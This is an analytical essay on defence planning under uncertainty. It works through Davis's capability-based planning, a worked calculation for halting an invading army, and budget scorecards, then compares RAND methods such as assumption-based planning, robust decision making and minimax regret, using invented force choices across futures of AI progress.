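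Planners then look for missions that recur across these wars. A complete list would be enormous, but Davis thinks leaders can ignore most of it, because the services will develop most capabilities without being asked. The defence secretary need not urge the Air Force to win control of the air, for example. That leaves a short list of what Davis calls operational challenges, such as halting an invading army quickly, destroying vehicles that carry missiles with mass-casualty weapons, and stopping the killing in a small war. Each is a job that a president might give a commander. Davis insists on defining the challenges as missions because the purpose of defence spending is to complete missions, and extra ships or communications bandwidth are only inputs.

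Next, planners vary the circumstances of each war. Davis sorts these into six groups:

- the political setting, including allies and warning
- each side's aims and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces actually fight
- terrain and weather
- the remaining assumptions in the model, such as how fast units move

The definition of success matters too, since halting an army early is much harder than halting it eventually.

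Pentagon analysts had thought the two-war construct covered the range of possible wars, since it assumed enemies stronger than seemed likely. Davis replies that the circumstances within a war often matter more than which war it is. He also thinks scenarios that are severe in one respect tend to be optimistic in another. An enemy preparing a very large army, for example, will probably give more warning. Despite the Pentagon's reputation for planning for the worst case, its scenarios made very optimistic assumptions about some important factors.

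Analysts can now assess the options, which might be different mixes of weapons, units, bases and command arrangements. They test each option on one mission across many circumstances and record where it succeeds, might succeed or fails. Davis prefers missions to whole wars because analysts can study missions more or less separately, much as programmers test one software module before running the whole program. He warns that the comparison is only approximate, since the few interactions between modules can be crucial and have caused large engineering projects to fail.

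Analysts also identify the components without which a mission fails. A quick halt requires forces and supplies in the region, working command and intelligence, a way past the enemy's air defences, and weapons that can destroy a moving column. Davis words the air-defence component as "suppress or avoid" so that the services can choose among destroying the defences, flying stealthy aircraft past them and firing from a distance.

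### Halting an invading army

Davis works through the quick halt in the most detail. An armoured army crosses a border, and the defenders try to stop it with aircraft and missiles alone. His illustrative goal is to stop it within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait. An army that meets little resistance on the ground covers 40 to 100 km a day, so the defenders have one to two and a half days.

The result depends mainly on five variables, which stand in for dozens of more detailed ones:

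- the army's average speed
- the number of armoured vehicles the defenders must destroy before it stops
- the days they spend suppressing air defences before they can attack it
- the vehicles each shooter destroys per day
- the number of shooters present on the first day

A "shooter" is an aircraft or missile launcher roughly equivalent to one F-16 fighter, and another 12 shooters arrive each day. The number of vehicles they must destroy to stop the army depends on its morale as well as its size. Davis's lower figure, 1,000, could be a fifth of the vehicles in a poorly motivated army of five divisions or half of those in a determined army of two.

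A simplified calculation shows how the variables combine. In a good case, the army moves at 35 km a day and stops after losing 1,000 vehicles. The defenders need one day to suppress the air defences and start with 100 shooters, each of which destroys four vehicles a day.

The shooters destroy nothing on the first day. On the second day their number rises from 112 to 124, an average of 118, and they destroy 472 vehicles. On the third day an average of 130 shooters destroy 520, bringing the total to 992. They destroy the last eight about 20 minutes into the fourth day. The army, moving at 35 km a day for just over three days, stops after about 105 km. In Davis's fuller model, this case falls just within the goal.

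In a bad case, the army moves at 70 km a day, stops only after losing 3,000 vehicles, and has air defences that take five days to suppress. The shooters and their kill rate are the same. On the sixth day, an average of 166 shooters destroy 664 vehicles. Over the next three days they destroy 712, 760 and 808, for a total of 2,944. They destroy the last 56 early on the tenth day, so the army stops after about 9.07 days and 635 km.

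The same calculation works for any case. If the army halts after *T* days, suppression lasts *S* days, each shooter kills *k* vehicles per day and the defenders start with *N* shooters, then *k* × [*N*(*T* − *S*) + 6(*T*² − *S*²)] equals the number of vehicles the defenders must destroy. The 6 is half of the 12 shooters that arrive each day. The distance the army advances is its speed multiplied by *T*.

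| Case | Days until halt | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Good case | 3.0 | 105 km |
| Good case, but 70 km a day | 3.0 | 211 km |
| Good case, but 3,000 vehicles | 6.2 | 218 km |
| Good case, but 5 days of suppression | 6.5 | 227 km |
| Good case, but 8 kills per shooter | 2.1 | 72 km |
| Good case, but 200 shooters | 2.1 | 75 km |
| Bad case | 9.1 | 635 km |

The calculation assumes that the defenders lose no shooters, the army keeps a constant speed until it suddenly stops, and allied ground troops do nothing. It is still good enough to show why Davis distrusts calculations around a single scenario. Taken one at a time, the three unfavourable changes add 106, 113 and 121 km. Adding these increases to the base case would give about 445 km for the bad case, which is 190 km too low, because a faster army also covers more ground in each extra day.

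*Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"* (Davis, Bigelow and McEver, 1999) draws the same distinction in general terms. Ordinary sensitivity analysis starts from one baseline and changes the assumptions one by one, while exploratory analysis, the method it recommends, changes them in combination. Exploratory analysis takes many runs, so it requires a simple model. *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"* (Davis and Carrillo, 1997) used a spreadsheet to run tens of thousands of cases of this problem, which the Pentagon's slow, detailed campaign simulations could not have done.

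Davis's chart of the halt problem covers 32 combinations of five variables, each with two values. By the simplified calculation, the army stops within 100 km in four of them, all with a slow army and one day of suppression, and the good case narrowly misses the 100 km goal. If suppression takes five days, the army covers 175 km at the slow speed and 350 km at the fast one before the defenders start shooting, so even a thousand shooters would be too late to meet the goal, like the bombers in the island example.

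AI would affect this mission through the same variables. Software that recognises vehicles better might raise the kills per shooter, and software that finds radars faster might shorten suppression. Planners who were told only that AI would make the force more "lethal" would not know which of the two they were buying. They need to know, because if suppression takes five days, no improvement in vehicle recognition would be enough to meet the goal.

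### When one of the five numbers is wrong

Kills per shooter is very uncertain, even though it seems like something engineers can measure. Davis, Bigelow and McEver (2000), in *Informing and Calibrating a Multiresolution Exploratory Analysis Model with High Resolution Simulation*, investigated a long-range missile that destroyed about three vehicles per shot in simulations for a 1996 study, but only a fifth to a tenth as many in simulations for a 1998 study.

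The missile was the same in 1998 as in 1996, but the enemy was more spread out and was driving through partly wooded country. The average gap between armoured vehicles was about 350 metres, compared with 50 to 100 metres on open ground in 1996. An army officer taking part in the simulation had to predict when a group of vehicles would reach a clearing and time the missile to arrive then. The columns moved at 76 km an hour, so if a missile was three minutes late, its target would have moved almost 4 km. Some of the clearings were also not clearings, because what looked like open ground in a picture from a distant aircraft could be a road broken up by small stands of trees when seen from directly above.

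If kills per shooter in the good case fell by the same factor, the army would stop after roughly 310 to 495 km instead of 105. Davis and colleagues explained most of the difference with a small model and concluded that effectiveness could vary a hundredfold with the circumstances. The five-variable summary is therefore only as reliable as the detailed work behind it, and Davis notes that it applies to the deserts of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. He recommends a family of models, with simple ones to survey many cases and detailed simulations, war games and field tests to check whether the simple ones are realistic.

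### Where to spend the next billion

A halting force that works in four cases out of 32 might still be a bad buy if the same money would do more elsewhere. Davis says no rigorous method exists for comparing missions, because the answer depends on how much leaders care about each kind of war. He treats the budget as a portfolio in which leaders balance different kinds of risk and offers a scorecard to organise the argument.

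The scorecard rates six possible purchases from 0 to 10, with the existing force at 5 in every column. The columns cover two classes of conflict, force management (keeping the services able to staff and sustain their commitments), and reassuring allies and deterring enemies. Davis made up all the numbers for illustration. The last column below is not in his original table.

| Purchase | Class A wars (weight 1/3) | Class B wars (1/6) | Force management (1/4) | Reassurance and deterrence (1/4) | Total score | Cost, $ billion | Total ÷ cost | Gain over 5.0 ÷ cost |
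|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small smart bombs | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 | 23.3 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 | 7.0 |
| Support for independent brigades | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Extra F-22 fighter squadron | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Command and intelligence package 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.4 |
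| Command and intelligence package 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7.0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.0 |

The smart bombs score 7 × 1/3 + 5 × 1/6 + 5 × 1/4 + 7 × 1/4, or about 6.17. Dividing by the cost of $0.05 billion gives 123, and Davis ranks the purchases by this ratio.

Dividing the total score by the cost is a mistake because 5 of the smart bombs' 6.17 points come from the force the country already has. A purchase that improved nothing and cost $10 million would keep a total of 5.0 and get a ratio of 500, four times that of the smart bombs. The gain over the baseline, 1.17 points for the smart bombs, should be divided by the cost instead. In this example the correction does not change the order, but it shrinks the headquarters' lead over the brigades to almost nothing, at 7.0 against 6.9.

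If all four columns were weighted equally, the brigades would overtake the headquarters, gaining 7.5 points per billion dollars while the headquarters stayed at 7.0. The smart bombs would stay at the top and the three most expensive purchases at the bottom. Davis proposes that leaders compare about three versions of a scorecard, weighted to reflect different but respectable opinions, such as those of someone worried about readiness today and someone worried about a powerful enemy in twenty years. If a purchase ranks high in all of them, even its critics would be embarrassed to reject it.

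In his experience such purchases are often dull things that no service fights for, such as large orders of precision munitions and spare parts for transport aircraft. The smart bombs, on which few careers depend, score the same as the F-22 squadron in every column and rank higher only because they cost a twelfth as much.

The scorecard is less exact than it looks. A $1 billion budget covers the top three purchases, which cost $0.6 billion, but the remaining $0.4 billion is not enough for the fighters. If two purchases solve the same problem, their gains cannot simply be added together. The value of an extra squadron also depends on how many the country already owns, and Davis says the first F-22s might be worth their high price to a force that had none. He admits that the results depend on the weights and on judgements about each score. He writes that the method works when somebody powerful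 and impartial runs the analysis and leaders are willing to decide without proof.

Davis argues that the odds of some wars are low precisely because the United States is ready for them. If it stopped preparing for an improbable invasion, the invasion might become more probable. A planner therefore can't set weights and spending simply by multiplying the probability of each war by the damage it would do. The argument is about deterrence and does not apply to every danger.

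### Units that fit together

Since planners do not know which wars will come, Davis wants them to build forces from parts that commanders can combine in different ways. He compares this to a builder who uses standard bricks and pipes in many houses. The parts include units such as brigades, their equipment, the operations they have practised, and the concepts for carrying out those operations. The Marine Corps already works much like this, and Marines dislike defining an expeditionary brigade because what goes into it depends on the job.

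Modular forces cost more than they seem to. Armies save money by having several brigades share support units, such as supply and repair, that are held at a higher level. If one brigade takes much of that support abroad, the brigades left at home may be unable to fight, so an army that appears to have several separately deployable brigades may in practice have only one. Buying support for independent brigades, as in Davis's scorecard, would fix this.

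Commanders also need practice at putting the parts together, because a force can have every part that a mission needs and still lack the capability to carry it out. The American invasion of Panama in 1989 combined the services well, but its planners had months to prepare. Davis thought that the United States in 2002 could not assemble such a force quickly, which is one reason his scorecard favours a standing headquarters.

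### A word with several meanings

Critics have complained since the beginning that nobody knows what capability-based planning is. The National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), a study of how the US Navy could use the method better, says that the government had no official definition four years after the review that adopted the method, and the council used Davis's definition.

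The word "capability" also causes confusion because countries define it differently. Taliaferro and colleagues collected five countries' official definitions. The American one is about completing a task under given conditions, while the Australian and Canadian ones are about achieving an effect. In the island example, sinking 80 transports is a task and preventing the landing is an effect. Mining the beaches, for instance, might prevent the landing without sinking 80 ships. Planners who start from the task have already ruled out some solutions.

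Taliaferro and colleagues reply that the definitions share three elements: the means to do something, the conditions that get in the way, and a standard of performance. They combine these into one definition. That answers the complaint about the word, but officials can still apply the word to whatever they were already doing. The Pentagon put it in the name of its requirements process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which it has since abolished. An outsider learns very little from the label, so it is better to check whether an office varies its assumptions, compares different solutions and works within a budget.

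### Equipment with more than one job

Budgeting is harder because the same equipment often serves several missions. Suppose a country needs aircraft for surveillance and strikes. A fleet of armed drones that can do both costs $100 million, while separate fleets would cost $70 million for surveillance and $60 million for strikes.

If one drone fleet can do both surveillance and strikes for $100 million, it costs less than two separate fleets priced at $70 million and $60 million. But if planners charge the drones' full price to each mission, the drones look more expensive in both comparisons, and the country spends $130 million on the separate fleets. If planners charge half the price to each mission, the drones look cheaper in both. If they charge $80 million to surveillance and $20 million to strikes, the drones look cheaper only for strikes. Accountants can defend any of these splits, even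 though the drones and their total price are the same in each.

Planners can avoid the problem by comparing whole forces and counting each price once. Davis's scorecard does something similar, since it rates each purchase in every column but counts its cost only once. But comparing whole forces means giving up the separation of missions that made the analysis manageable, and it can overstate the drones' value. If both missions come up on the same night, the country needs either two fleets of drones or a decision about which mission to drop. Davis doesn't expect exact answers. He thinks anyone who believes analysts can readily work out the relative worth of one more fighter or tank company has a simplistic idea of war.

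### Planning without an enemy

Pietrucha complains that capability-based planning has replaced strategy. He calls the approach intellectually lazy because planners no longer have to study an adversary's geography, culture, alliances or way of fighting. In his view, it reduces the enemy to a collection of weapons on a flat, featureless Earth. He contrasts this with AirLand Battle, which rested on detailed study of how the Soviet army would fight.

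His best example is a short-range stealth fighter. It would have been an excellent weapon in Europe in 1990, because NATO had plenty of airfields protected against attack. In the Pacific the distances are huge, and the only viable base for flying short-range fighters against China is Okinawa, which Chinese missiles could destroy. He would rank range and payload well above stealth there and choose a bomber. A planner working from a generic requirement to "get past advanced air defences" could buy the fighter without noticing that it was poorly suited to the Pacific.

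This is a strong argument against the method as the 2001 review described it, but a much weaker one against Davis, whose planners would have to vary the bases, the distances and the enemy's strategy, and would see the fighter fail in the Pacific cases. Pietrucha's example could even support Davis, since someone who had studied only the European war would have bought the same fighter. But Pietrucha is right that planners who study 32 versions of an invasion know less about each than planners who spend years on one enemy, and adding more cases does not solve this. Davis concedes that serious planning needs concrete, specific scenarios, and that people think harder about problems that seem real.

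Pietrucha also argues that the approach deterred nobody, citing al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Russia, China and others that continued to challenge the United States after 2001. That is poor evidence, because nobody knows what they would have done if the Pentagon had planned differently. Deterrence also failed in Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990, before the review existed.

### Room for favourite weapons

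Pietrucha quotes a rude translation of "capability-based planning" by Sharon Burke, a former assistant secretary of defence. She wrote that the Pentagon no longer knew who the enemy was but "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway". Almost any weapon is useful for some task in some imaginable war, so a planner who accepts a very wide range of challenges gives every programme office a reason to keep going. Kennedy's officials had the same trouble with their flexible strategy in the 1960s.

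The F-22 was the most prominent case. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) recounts how critics accused defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld of favouring advanced aircraft while soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan went short. James Mattis, then the Marine general leading Joint Forces Command, suggested that the Pentagon might have lost public support when it stopped naming threats. Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, went back to planning mainly for specific, current dangers. He planned to add about 20,000 soldiers and move money from fighters to drones and simpler aircraft.

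The magazine, published by an association that supports the Air Force, argued that Gates had gone too far and that planners should mix both methods. It blamed older, threat-based planning for surprises including the Gulf War, Kosovo, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban. But the insurgency and the Taliban's revival came after 2001, when capability-based planning was official policy. These surprises are therefore evidence against both methods, or perhaps evidence that no method can prevent surprises.

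Defenders of capability-based planning reply that point scenarios were no better at restraining the services. The National Research Council describes offices that worked in isolation on a few narrow scenarios, with assumptions outsiders couldn't see, often to promote a particular programme. Their studies tended to protect existing forces and replace old equipment with new equipment of the same kind. GAO later found similar habits in the Pentagon's joint scenario process. Favouritism therefore has other causes, but the reply does not show that capability-based planning reduces it. Budget comparisons might, because it is harder for a service to show how much its weapon adds per dollar, compared with a cheap bomb and a headquarters, than to show only that the weapon could be useful. If planners drop that comparison, as in the 2001 passage, Burke's translation is fair.

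### A largely false dispute

Kathleen Hicks called the argument between threat-based and capability-based planning "a largely false debate" in *Bad Idea* (2017), a short article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Hicks later became deputy defence secretary and created the Analysis Working Group. She writes that capability-based planning has always included assessing threats, and that the two methods differ in the range of threats they examine. She suspects that people who want to return to threat-based planning like the word "threat" more than the old practice of planning for two wars.

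Davis made much the same point in 2002. He called the comparison with threat-based planning a red herring, because nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year, roughly the American defence budget at the time, on insurance against abstract possibilities. In his view, the real contrast is between planning for many circumstances and depending on one bounding threat or a few point scenarios. The National Research Council also faults the old method more for its point scenarios than for its use of threats.

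The two methods overlap in practice. Taliaferro and colleagues say a ministry must have scenarios, among other things, before it can begin capability-based planning. In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (2009), Abbass, Bender and colleagues say that defence capability planning usually relies on scenarios. They demonstrate this by calculating which mix of army vehicles would work across many generated scenarios.

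Hicks is right about the names, but one of her claims is out of date. She wrote that nobody in 2017 advocated planning for only two threats. American planning now centres on one, an invasion of Taiwan, which supporters of this approach treat as a bounding threat.

The two methods can also lead planners to buy different things. Suppose the Pentagon can afford one improvement to the halting force. It could double the shooters to 200, double the kills per shooter to eight, or buy weapons that reduce air-defence suppression from five days to one. In a point scenario built on the good case, suppression already takes only one day, so those weapons would not help. Doubling the kills per shooter is the best choice, cutting the army's advance from 105 km to 72 km, well within the goal.

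In the bad case, the weapons that shorten suppression help most, cutting the advance from 635 km to 436 km. Doubling the kills cuts it to 502 km, and doubling the shooters cuts it to 540 km. No single improvement brings it close to 100 km. A planner with only the good-case scenario would buy better munitions and report that the problem was solved. A capability-based planner would see both results and would then have to persuade somebody to decide how much the bad case matters.

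## Choosing forces without agreed probabilities

If leaders agreed on the odds of the good and bad cases, they could decide whether to buy better munitions for the halting force or weapons that shorten the time needed to suppress air defences. The munitions cut the attacking army's advance by 33 km more than the suppression weapons in the good case, but by 66 km less in the bad case. Leaders who care only about the average distance should therefore buy the suppression weapons if the bad case has more than a one-in-three chance.

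If one official puts the chance of a scenario at 20% and another at 50%, they may buy different weapons, and under deep uncertainty neither can show that the other is wrong. Davis's *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012) reviews two decades of work on this problem and lists seven responses. The four classic ones are to buy time, buy information, plan against a threat worse than the expected one, and buy insurance. He thinks the other three are harder: anticipating problems, preparing to cope with surprises, and heading off trouble early.

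In methods built for deep uncertainty, planners start with a force they might buy, look for futures in which it would fail, and try to change it so that it fails in fewer of them. They use scenarios as tests, so nobody has to believe that any particular one will happen. RAND developed many of these methods and has also published much of the evidence in their favour.

### Finding what a plan rests on

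In the late 1980s the US Army was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. RAND proposed starting from something planners could know, namely the assumptions in their existing plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out the resulting method in five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions, including those nobody wrote down. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
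2. Find the ones that plausible events could break within the planning period.
3. Name signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare now for its failure.

The plan for the Columbia-class submarines, for example, assumes that enemies cannot find them, and faster scientific progress could make that assumption false. A signpost might be a foreign navy tracking one of its own submarines across an ocean for a week. Making the boats quieter would be a shaping action. Keeping enough bombers and land-based missiles to take over the submarines' job would be a hedge.

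Hedges take the most work because planners have to plan again for a plausible world in which the assumption has failed, as Dewar and colleagues recommend. They also recommend signposts that are unambiguous and hard to fake. Such signposts are hard to find here because a navy that could track submarines would hide that ability. If a replacement takes 12 years to field and the signpost gives three years' warning, the country has a nine-year gap unless it has already paid for a hedge.

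A later book by Dewar, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives examples of the method's use. In 1987 the method revealed that a proposed military doctrine relied on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The drafters rewrote the doctrine to say that keeping the lead was important. The United States did keep it, so the case shows that the method can reveal unstated assumptions, but not that revealing them prevents surprise. In late 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done much to prepare.

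Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. They judge their own method by whether planners find it useful, and by 1993 parts of the Army did. The other services and at least two foreign militaries later used it. Usefulness to planners is a weak test, because they can like a method that makes them feel prepared even if it doesn't improve their plans.

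### Testing an option in many futures

Assumption-based planning tests an existing plan, mostly by considering what happens if a single assumption fails. Exploratory analysis varies assumptions in combination, as Davis did with the halt problem. His review for RAND adds that planners may also be wrong about the model itself. For example, they might know every input to a simulation of drone warfare but have left out the reason drones fail.

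A simple model can run tens of thousands of cases quickly, but no committee can discuss that many. Davis recommends exploring the whole range first and then picking a few test cases that cover the different kinds of difficulty. In a RAND study of long-range conventional strikes, the first of three test cases required a very fast response, the second required finding mobile targets, and the third required destroying deeply buried bunkers. A force that passes all three should be able to cope with whatever war arrives. This resembles the old claim for a bounding threat, with the advantage that planners choose the tests after looking at many cases. They can still miss a kind of difficulty that their model leaves out.

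Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, adds repeated testing and revision. Planners first agree on their goals, their options, the uncertainties and a model that connects them. They run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures and use statistical software to look for what the failures have in common. Finally they compare the trade-offs, revise the options and run them again.

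Davis illustrates the search for failures with a study of water supply. About 75% of the futures in which the basic plan did badly fell into two groups. In one, the population grew fast and people saved little water voluntarily, so the plan could not meet demand. In the other, the population grew slowly and people saved a lot, so expensive measures proved unnecessary. A defence planner should care about both kinds of failure, since a country can also waste money preparing for AI that never arrives.

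*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to choosing which mix of aircraft munitions to buy. RAND calls it a proof-of-concept demonstration. The study is evidence that analysts can use the method for this kind of decision, but not that the resulting stockpile would do better in a war.

### Three forces and three futures

In an invented example of such a comparison, a country can afford one of three forces, which all cost the same. Analysts score each force in each future on its most important missions, using a scale where today's force scores 50 and there is no upper limit. The figure in brackets is the regret, the gap between a force's score and the best score available in that future.

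| Force | Slow AI progress | Steady AI progress | Fast AI progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed-heavy | 80 (0) | 55 (10) | 20 (70) | 70 |
| Autonomous-heavy | 30 (50) | 65 (0) | 90 (0) | 50 |
| Mixed | 65 (15) | 62 (3) | 68 (22) | 22 |

If AI advances quickly, the best force scores 90 and the crewed-heavy force scores 20, so a country that bought the crewed-heavy force would have a regret of 70. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the mixed force, even though it is not the best in any of the three futures.

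Planners can also work out which probabilities would give each force the highest average score. The mixed force beats the crewed-heavy one if 7 times the chance of steady progress plus 48 times the chance of fast progress is more than 15 times the chance of slow progress. It beats the autonomous-heavy one if 35 times the chance of slow progress is more than 3 times the chance of steady progress plus 22 times the chance of fast progress. The multipliers are the gaps between the two forces' scores in each scenario. The table shows the chance of slow progress that favours each force, with the remaining probability assigned to steady progress.

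| Chance of fast progress | Autonomous-heavy is best | Mixed is best | Crewed-heavy is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 8% | 8% to 32% | above 32% |
| 10% | below 13% | 13% to 50% | above 50% |
| 20% | below 18% | 18% to 69% | above 69% |
| 30% | below 23% | above 23% | never |
| 50% | below 33% | above 33% | never |
| 65% | always | never | never |

One official might give fast progress a 10% chance and slow progress a 40% chance, while another gives them 40% and 30%. Both should buy the mixed force, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about the forecast. An official who gives fast progress a 65% chance should buy the autonomous-heavy force whatever else they believe, so the first two would still need to settle their disagreement with that official.

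A forecast can help even if planners have little confidence in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If planners use that as the chance of fast progress, which is a crude substitution, the mixed force is the best choice if the chance of slow progress is between 18% and 69%.

Savage's rule is one way to define robustness. Another is to choose the force that is the best bet under the widest range of beliefs. If every possible combination of odds counts equally, the autonomous-heavy force wins narrowly on that rule. It is the best bet in about 43% of combinations, compared with 40% for the mixed force and 16% for the crewed-heavy force. Two analysts who both recommend "the robust option" can therefore be recommending different forces, so leaders should ask which rule each one used.

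### An extra option and a missing future

Regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose planners add a fourth force, made up only of cheap drone swarms, that would score 5 under slow progress, 30 under steady progress and 125 under fast progress. Its largest regret is 75, so nobody would choose it under Savage's rule. But it raises the best score under fast progress to 125, which increases the mixed force's regret in that scenario from 22 to 57 and the autonomous-heavy force's from 0 to 35. The autonomous-heavy force's largest regret is still 50, under slow progress. It therefore now beats the mixed force under Savage's rule, although neither force's scores have changed.

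Average scores avoid this problem, because whatever odds a planner chooses, adding the swarm proposal cannot change which of the other two forces has the higher average. A service that wanted the autonomous-heavy force could exploit this flaw in regret by adding an extravagant option it never meant to buy. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, similarly warns that people can game a decision by adding redundant data and model runs until other views disappear. One precaution is to show leaders the scores as well as the regrets, because the mixed force's worst score is 62 and the autonomous-heavy force's is 30, with or without the swarms.

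Leaving out a future can distort the choice more. The crewed aircraft in the mixed force direct the uncrewed ones by radio, but none of the three futures specifies whether the radios work. Suppose planners add a future in which the enemy jams them. The crewed-heavy force scores 75, the autonomous-heavy force, whose aircraft can finish a mission alone, scores 60, and the mixed force scores 15. The mixed force's largest regret is now 60, so planners would choose the autonomous-heavy force, whose largest regret is 50.

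Assumption-based planning might have found this problem, since the radio link is the kind of assumption that planners forget to write down. Planners can then revise the force, as in robust decision making. Suppose they give the mixed force's uncrewed aircraft enough autonomy to finish a mission alone. The force's score then falls by two points in each of the original futures but rises from 15 to 50 under jamming. The revised force's largest regret is 25, the lowest of any force.

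The loop repairs only the failures that somebody has thought of. Running thousands of futures helps less than it seems to, because simulations that vary the speed of AI progress will never show radios being jammed unless someone has put radios in the model.

### Changing course later

In practice governments revisit their decisions, though this section has so far assumed that the country buys one force and keeps it. Davis argues that planners should build the likely revisions into the plan from the start. He cites a comparison of two climate strategies. A crash programme to cut pollution did well only in the small set of futures where the economy grew fast and emissions stayed closely tied to growth. A "safety valve" strategy began the same way but slowed down if costs ran too high, and it gave reasonable results in almost every future.

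Adaptive pathways take this idea further. Researchers in the Netherlands developed the best-known version for flood defence and water supply. Planners work out the conditions under which each option would stop meeting its goals and which other options the country could still switch to. They map the possible routes and commit only to the first step. A first step that leaves several routes open may be worth more than a slightly better one that closes them.

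Suppose the country in the example buys the mixed force, along with spare production capacity and training places that would let it convert the force later. These preparations lower the force's score by three points, to 59 under steady progress. If signposts show fast progress, the country converts the force and scores 83, and if they show slow progress, it converts the force the other way and scores 73. The largest regret is 7, compared with 22 without the preparations.

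The result depends on reading the signposts correctly and in time. If the conversion takes too long, the country has given up three points for no benefit, and its largest regret is 25, higher than if it had never bought the flexibility. If it converts to a crewed-heavy force just before AI speeds up, it can end up with a score close to 20 and a regret close to 70. Signposts for AI are also easy to choose badly. A planner who had picked ARC-AGI-3 would have seen scores rise sharply during 2026 without learning whether anyone could use the models to fly a drone.

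Flexibility isn't always worth its price. RAND studied whether the Pentagon should pay a second company to build the Joint Strike Fighter. Competition would have had to save 30% to cover its cost, so the researchers advised staying with a single winner. They also advised the Pentagon to consider paying a possible competitor to stay capable of building the next major upgrade to the aircraft's mission systems. This would cost much less and would give future managers a choice they might not otherwise have.

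### What robustness costs

An obvious objection to choosing a robust force is that it does worse than the best force for the future that happens. In the example, a planner who believes there is an 80% chance of fast progress and a 10% chance of each of the other two futures expects 81.5 points from the autonomous-heavy force and 67.1 from the mixed one. If that planner is right about the odds, the mixed force scores 14.4 points lower on average, which is a large loss to accept for protection against being wrong.

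Davis replies in his review for RAND that hedging is worth more than the last increments of performance in the expected case. This is clearly true of the invented forces if the expected case is steady progress, since switching from the autonomous-heavy force to the mixed one loses three points in that case and gains 35 under slow progress. It is less true if the expected case is fast progress, where the switch loses 22 points. His argument is strongest when several options do about equally well in the expected case, which planners have to check.

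The case for robustness is also weaker when planners have good data. RAND's work on Army supplies during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan relied mostly on recent records of what units had ordered, and it helped keep them supplied. A planner with several years of order records for a truck part can decide how many to stock without considering a thousand possible futures.

A related complaint is that robust methods favour mediocre forces. Whether that is fair depends on what the scores mean. If a force needs 60 points to win, the mixed force wins in all three futures, the autonomous-heavy force in two and the crewed-heavy force in one. If it needs 70, the mixed force loses in all three, while each of the others wins in one. In that case, if a narrow defeat is as bad as a crushing one, the mixed force is the worst choice, and the country would do better to choose a force suited to the future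 it thinks most likely.

Defenders of robust methods can answer that analysts should count the futures in which a force meets the standard, as many robust analyses already do, and that planners can look for a better option when none of the existing ones is good enough. Both replies are sound, but they require someone to set the standard. Defence ministries find that hard, and a score averaged over many missions can hide the standard they set.

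### The forecast hidden in the list

Planners who refuse to assign probabilities still have to choose which futures to test, and leaving a future out has the same effect as giving it zero probability. In the example, if planners leave out the slow future, the autonomous-heavy force wins with a largest regret of zero. If they leave out the fast future instead, the crewed-heavy force wins with a largest regret of 10, against 15 for the mixed force and 50 for the autonomous-heavy one. Any of the forces can win, depending on which futures planners include.

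Including a future in the analysis is a judgement, as is leaving one out, because Savage's minimax regret rule gives a one-in-a-million future as much weight as a likely one. A planner who tests only "plausible" futures has already made a vague forecast by deciding which ones are worth considering.

Supporters can reply that a list of futures is easier to challenge than a single forecast buried in a simulation, because an official who thinks the fast future is missing can point to the gap. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change, and that the aim is better decisions. That is a good reason not to rely on one prediction, but planners still have to judge which futures to include.

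Planners do better to bring the probabilities back at the end and ask how likely a future has to be before it changes the choice. Suppose the three speeds of AI progress are equally likely whenever the radios work. The original mixed force is then the best choice if the chance of jamming is below about 5%, the revised one is best between 5% and 12%, the autonomous-heavy force is best between 12% and 40%, and the crewed-heavy force is best above that. Officials don't need to agree on the exact chance of jamming, only on which range it falls in. If some put it at 3% and others at 30%, the analysis identifies their disagreement but does not resolve it.

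### RAND's advice to the Air Force

The US Air Force asked which of these methods should guide its investments, having recently set up an office, the Air Force Warfighting Integration Capability, to develop new concepts and design the future force. In *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) compared the methods already in use with those for deep uncertainty. They recommended the latter, especially robust decision making, for decisions where planners lack the evidence to assign probabilities to future threats. Leaders would get curves showing what each set of investments gains and gives up compared with carrying on as before, rather than a single answer.

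RAND helped to invent the method it was recommending, so its endorsement is not independent. The study is more convincing about the difficulties, which RAND had less reason to exaggerate. At a workshop, RAND experts and Air Force officials tried to frame one decision in the new way and found layers of complexity in it. The participants worried that suitable models might not exist or might not be realistic enough. They also doubted that the office had enough people, and thought the staff might have to build the necessary skills from scratch.

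Leftwich and colleagues therefore proposed that the Air Force start with one real investment decision and compare several sets of investments across a wide range of futures, mostly by qualitative judgement. They thought this would take 8 to 12 months, including collecting the data and discussing the results. The officials would need basic data on existing forces, secrecy rules that let both analysts and decision-makers see the work, and the patience to revise the question several times.

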